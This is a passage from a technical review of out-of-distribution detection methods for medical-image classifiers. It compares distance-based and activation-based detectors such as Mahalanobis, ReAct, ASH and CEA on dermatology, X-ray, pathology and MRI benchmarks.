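Feature distances were of little use when the images differed only in the disease. Di Salvo and colleagues treated one group of lesions in a collection of skin images as familiar and another as OOD, and every detector had an AUC between 49% and 59%. The familiar group had only 1,535 training images, which may have contributed to the low scores. But the result is consistent with the drop on tumours from the same hospital and scanner, and with the Mahalanobis score's weaker results within the lung. Much of the success of distance scores on medical images therefore seems to come from detecting a new scanner, stain or organ.

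Subtle changes were already a problem in 2020, when *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues) tested detection methods on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. Methods that did well on some kinds of OOD image failed on images close to the training data.

### Do rankings from natural images carry over?

ImageNet results with ResNet-50 are probably a poor guide to choosing a detector for a hospital. In those tests, ReAct, ASH and SCALE all improved on the energy score, by wide margins on some test sets. On OpenMIBOOD, they did worse than the feature-based scores, and on whole pathology slides ReAct and SCALE did worse than the energy score alone. ViM did comparatively well on both ImageNet and OpenMIBOOD, but it averaged only 57.4% in the experiments of Di Salvo and colleagues because its logits came from a weak added classifier.

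Rankings also vary within natural images, so image subject matter cannot be the only cause. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on ImageNet, ASH had an average AUC of 70.9% with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 26.3% with ConvNeXt-Base, a larger version of the same design. ReAct reached 77.9% and 80.9% with the same two models.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) applied ReAct and ASH-S to nine scores on a VGG-13 and a ResNet-18. ReAct increased the average error of all nine on both networks, although it helped some scores reach the top group on CIFAR-100. ASH-S made little difference on average.

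Feature distances can also work best on natural images: Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis++ was the best method for 30 of 44 ImageNet networks. The medical studies give good reason not to rely on a ranking of detectors from one ResNet-50, but they do not show that medical images need their own detectors. A fair test would run the same detectors on medical and natural images with the same architecture, number of classes and kind of pretraining.

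### Measuring extreme activations on medical images

There seems to be no published test of CEA on medical images. The closest experiment is an older one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021), which measured how unusually high each activation was compared with those of training images.

For each unit, they computed

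p = (number of training images with an activation at least as high + 1) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of training images used for comparison. They then searched each layer for the group of units whose low p-values were jointly the most surprising. With 999 training images, an activation above all of them gets p = 0.001, whether it exceeds the previous maximum slightly or a hundredfold. Like CEA with the ℓ0 norm, the method registers that an activation is extreme but not by how much. Unlike CEA, it judges each unit against that unit's own range.

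The classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on images from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments that dermatologists use. The OOD images were photographs of skin disease taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 74.4 |
| Unusually high activations, pooling layer | 62.7 |
| Unusually high activations, first convolution | 41.6 |
| First convolution, after altering the images | 85.4 |
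| Sum over all layers, after altering the images | 91.0 |

On unaltered images, high activations were a weaker signal than MSP. The method did better only after Kim and colleagues slightly altered every image, familiar or not, using the gradient of the training loss. They chose settings for this step that reduced MSP's AUC to 50% on the OOD images, so the 91.0% appears to depend on OOD data. They also found that detectors flagged unfamiliar images of darker skin more readily than those of lighter skin, probably because the training data contained few examples of darker skin.

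Another early method, *FRODO* (2019), uses the intermediate activations of a chest X-ray network. It measures their Mahalanobis distance from the activations on the training data, so it does not single out extreme values.

The brain scans in OpenMIBOOD would be a good test of CEA. MRI brightness has no fixed scale, and the standardisation Gutbrod and colleagues applied does not cap the brightest values. Clipping with ReAct raised the energy score's near-OOD AUC on these scans from 49.4% to 70.2%, which suggests that large activations had made some unfamiliar scans look familiar. The Mahalanobis score already reaches 96.2% without any correction, so CEA would have to match that to be worth adding.
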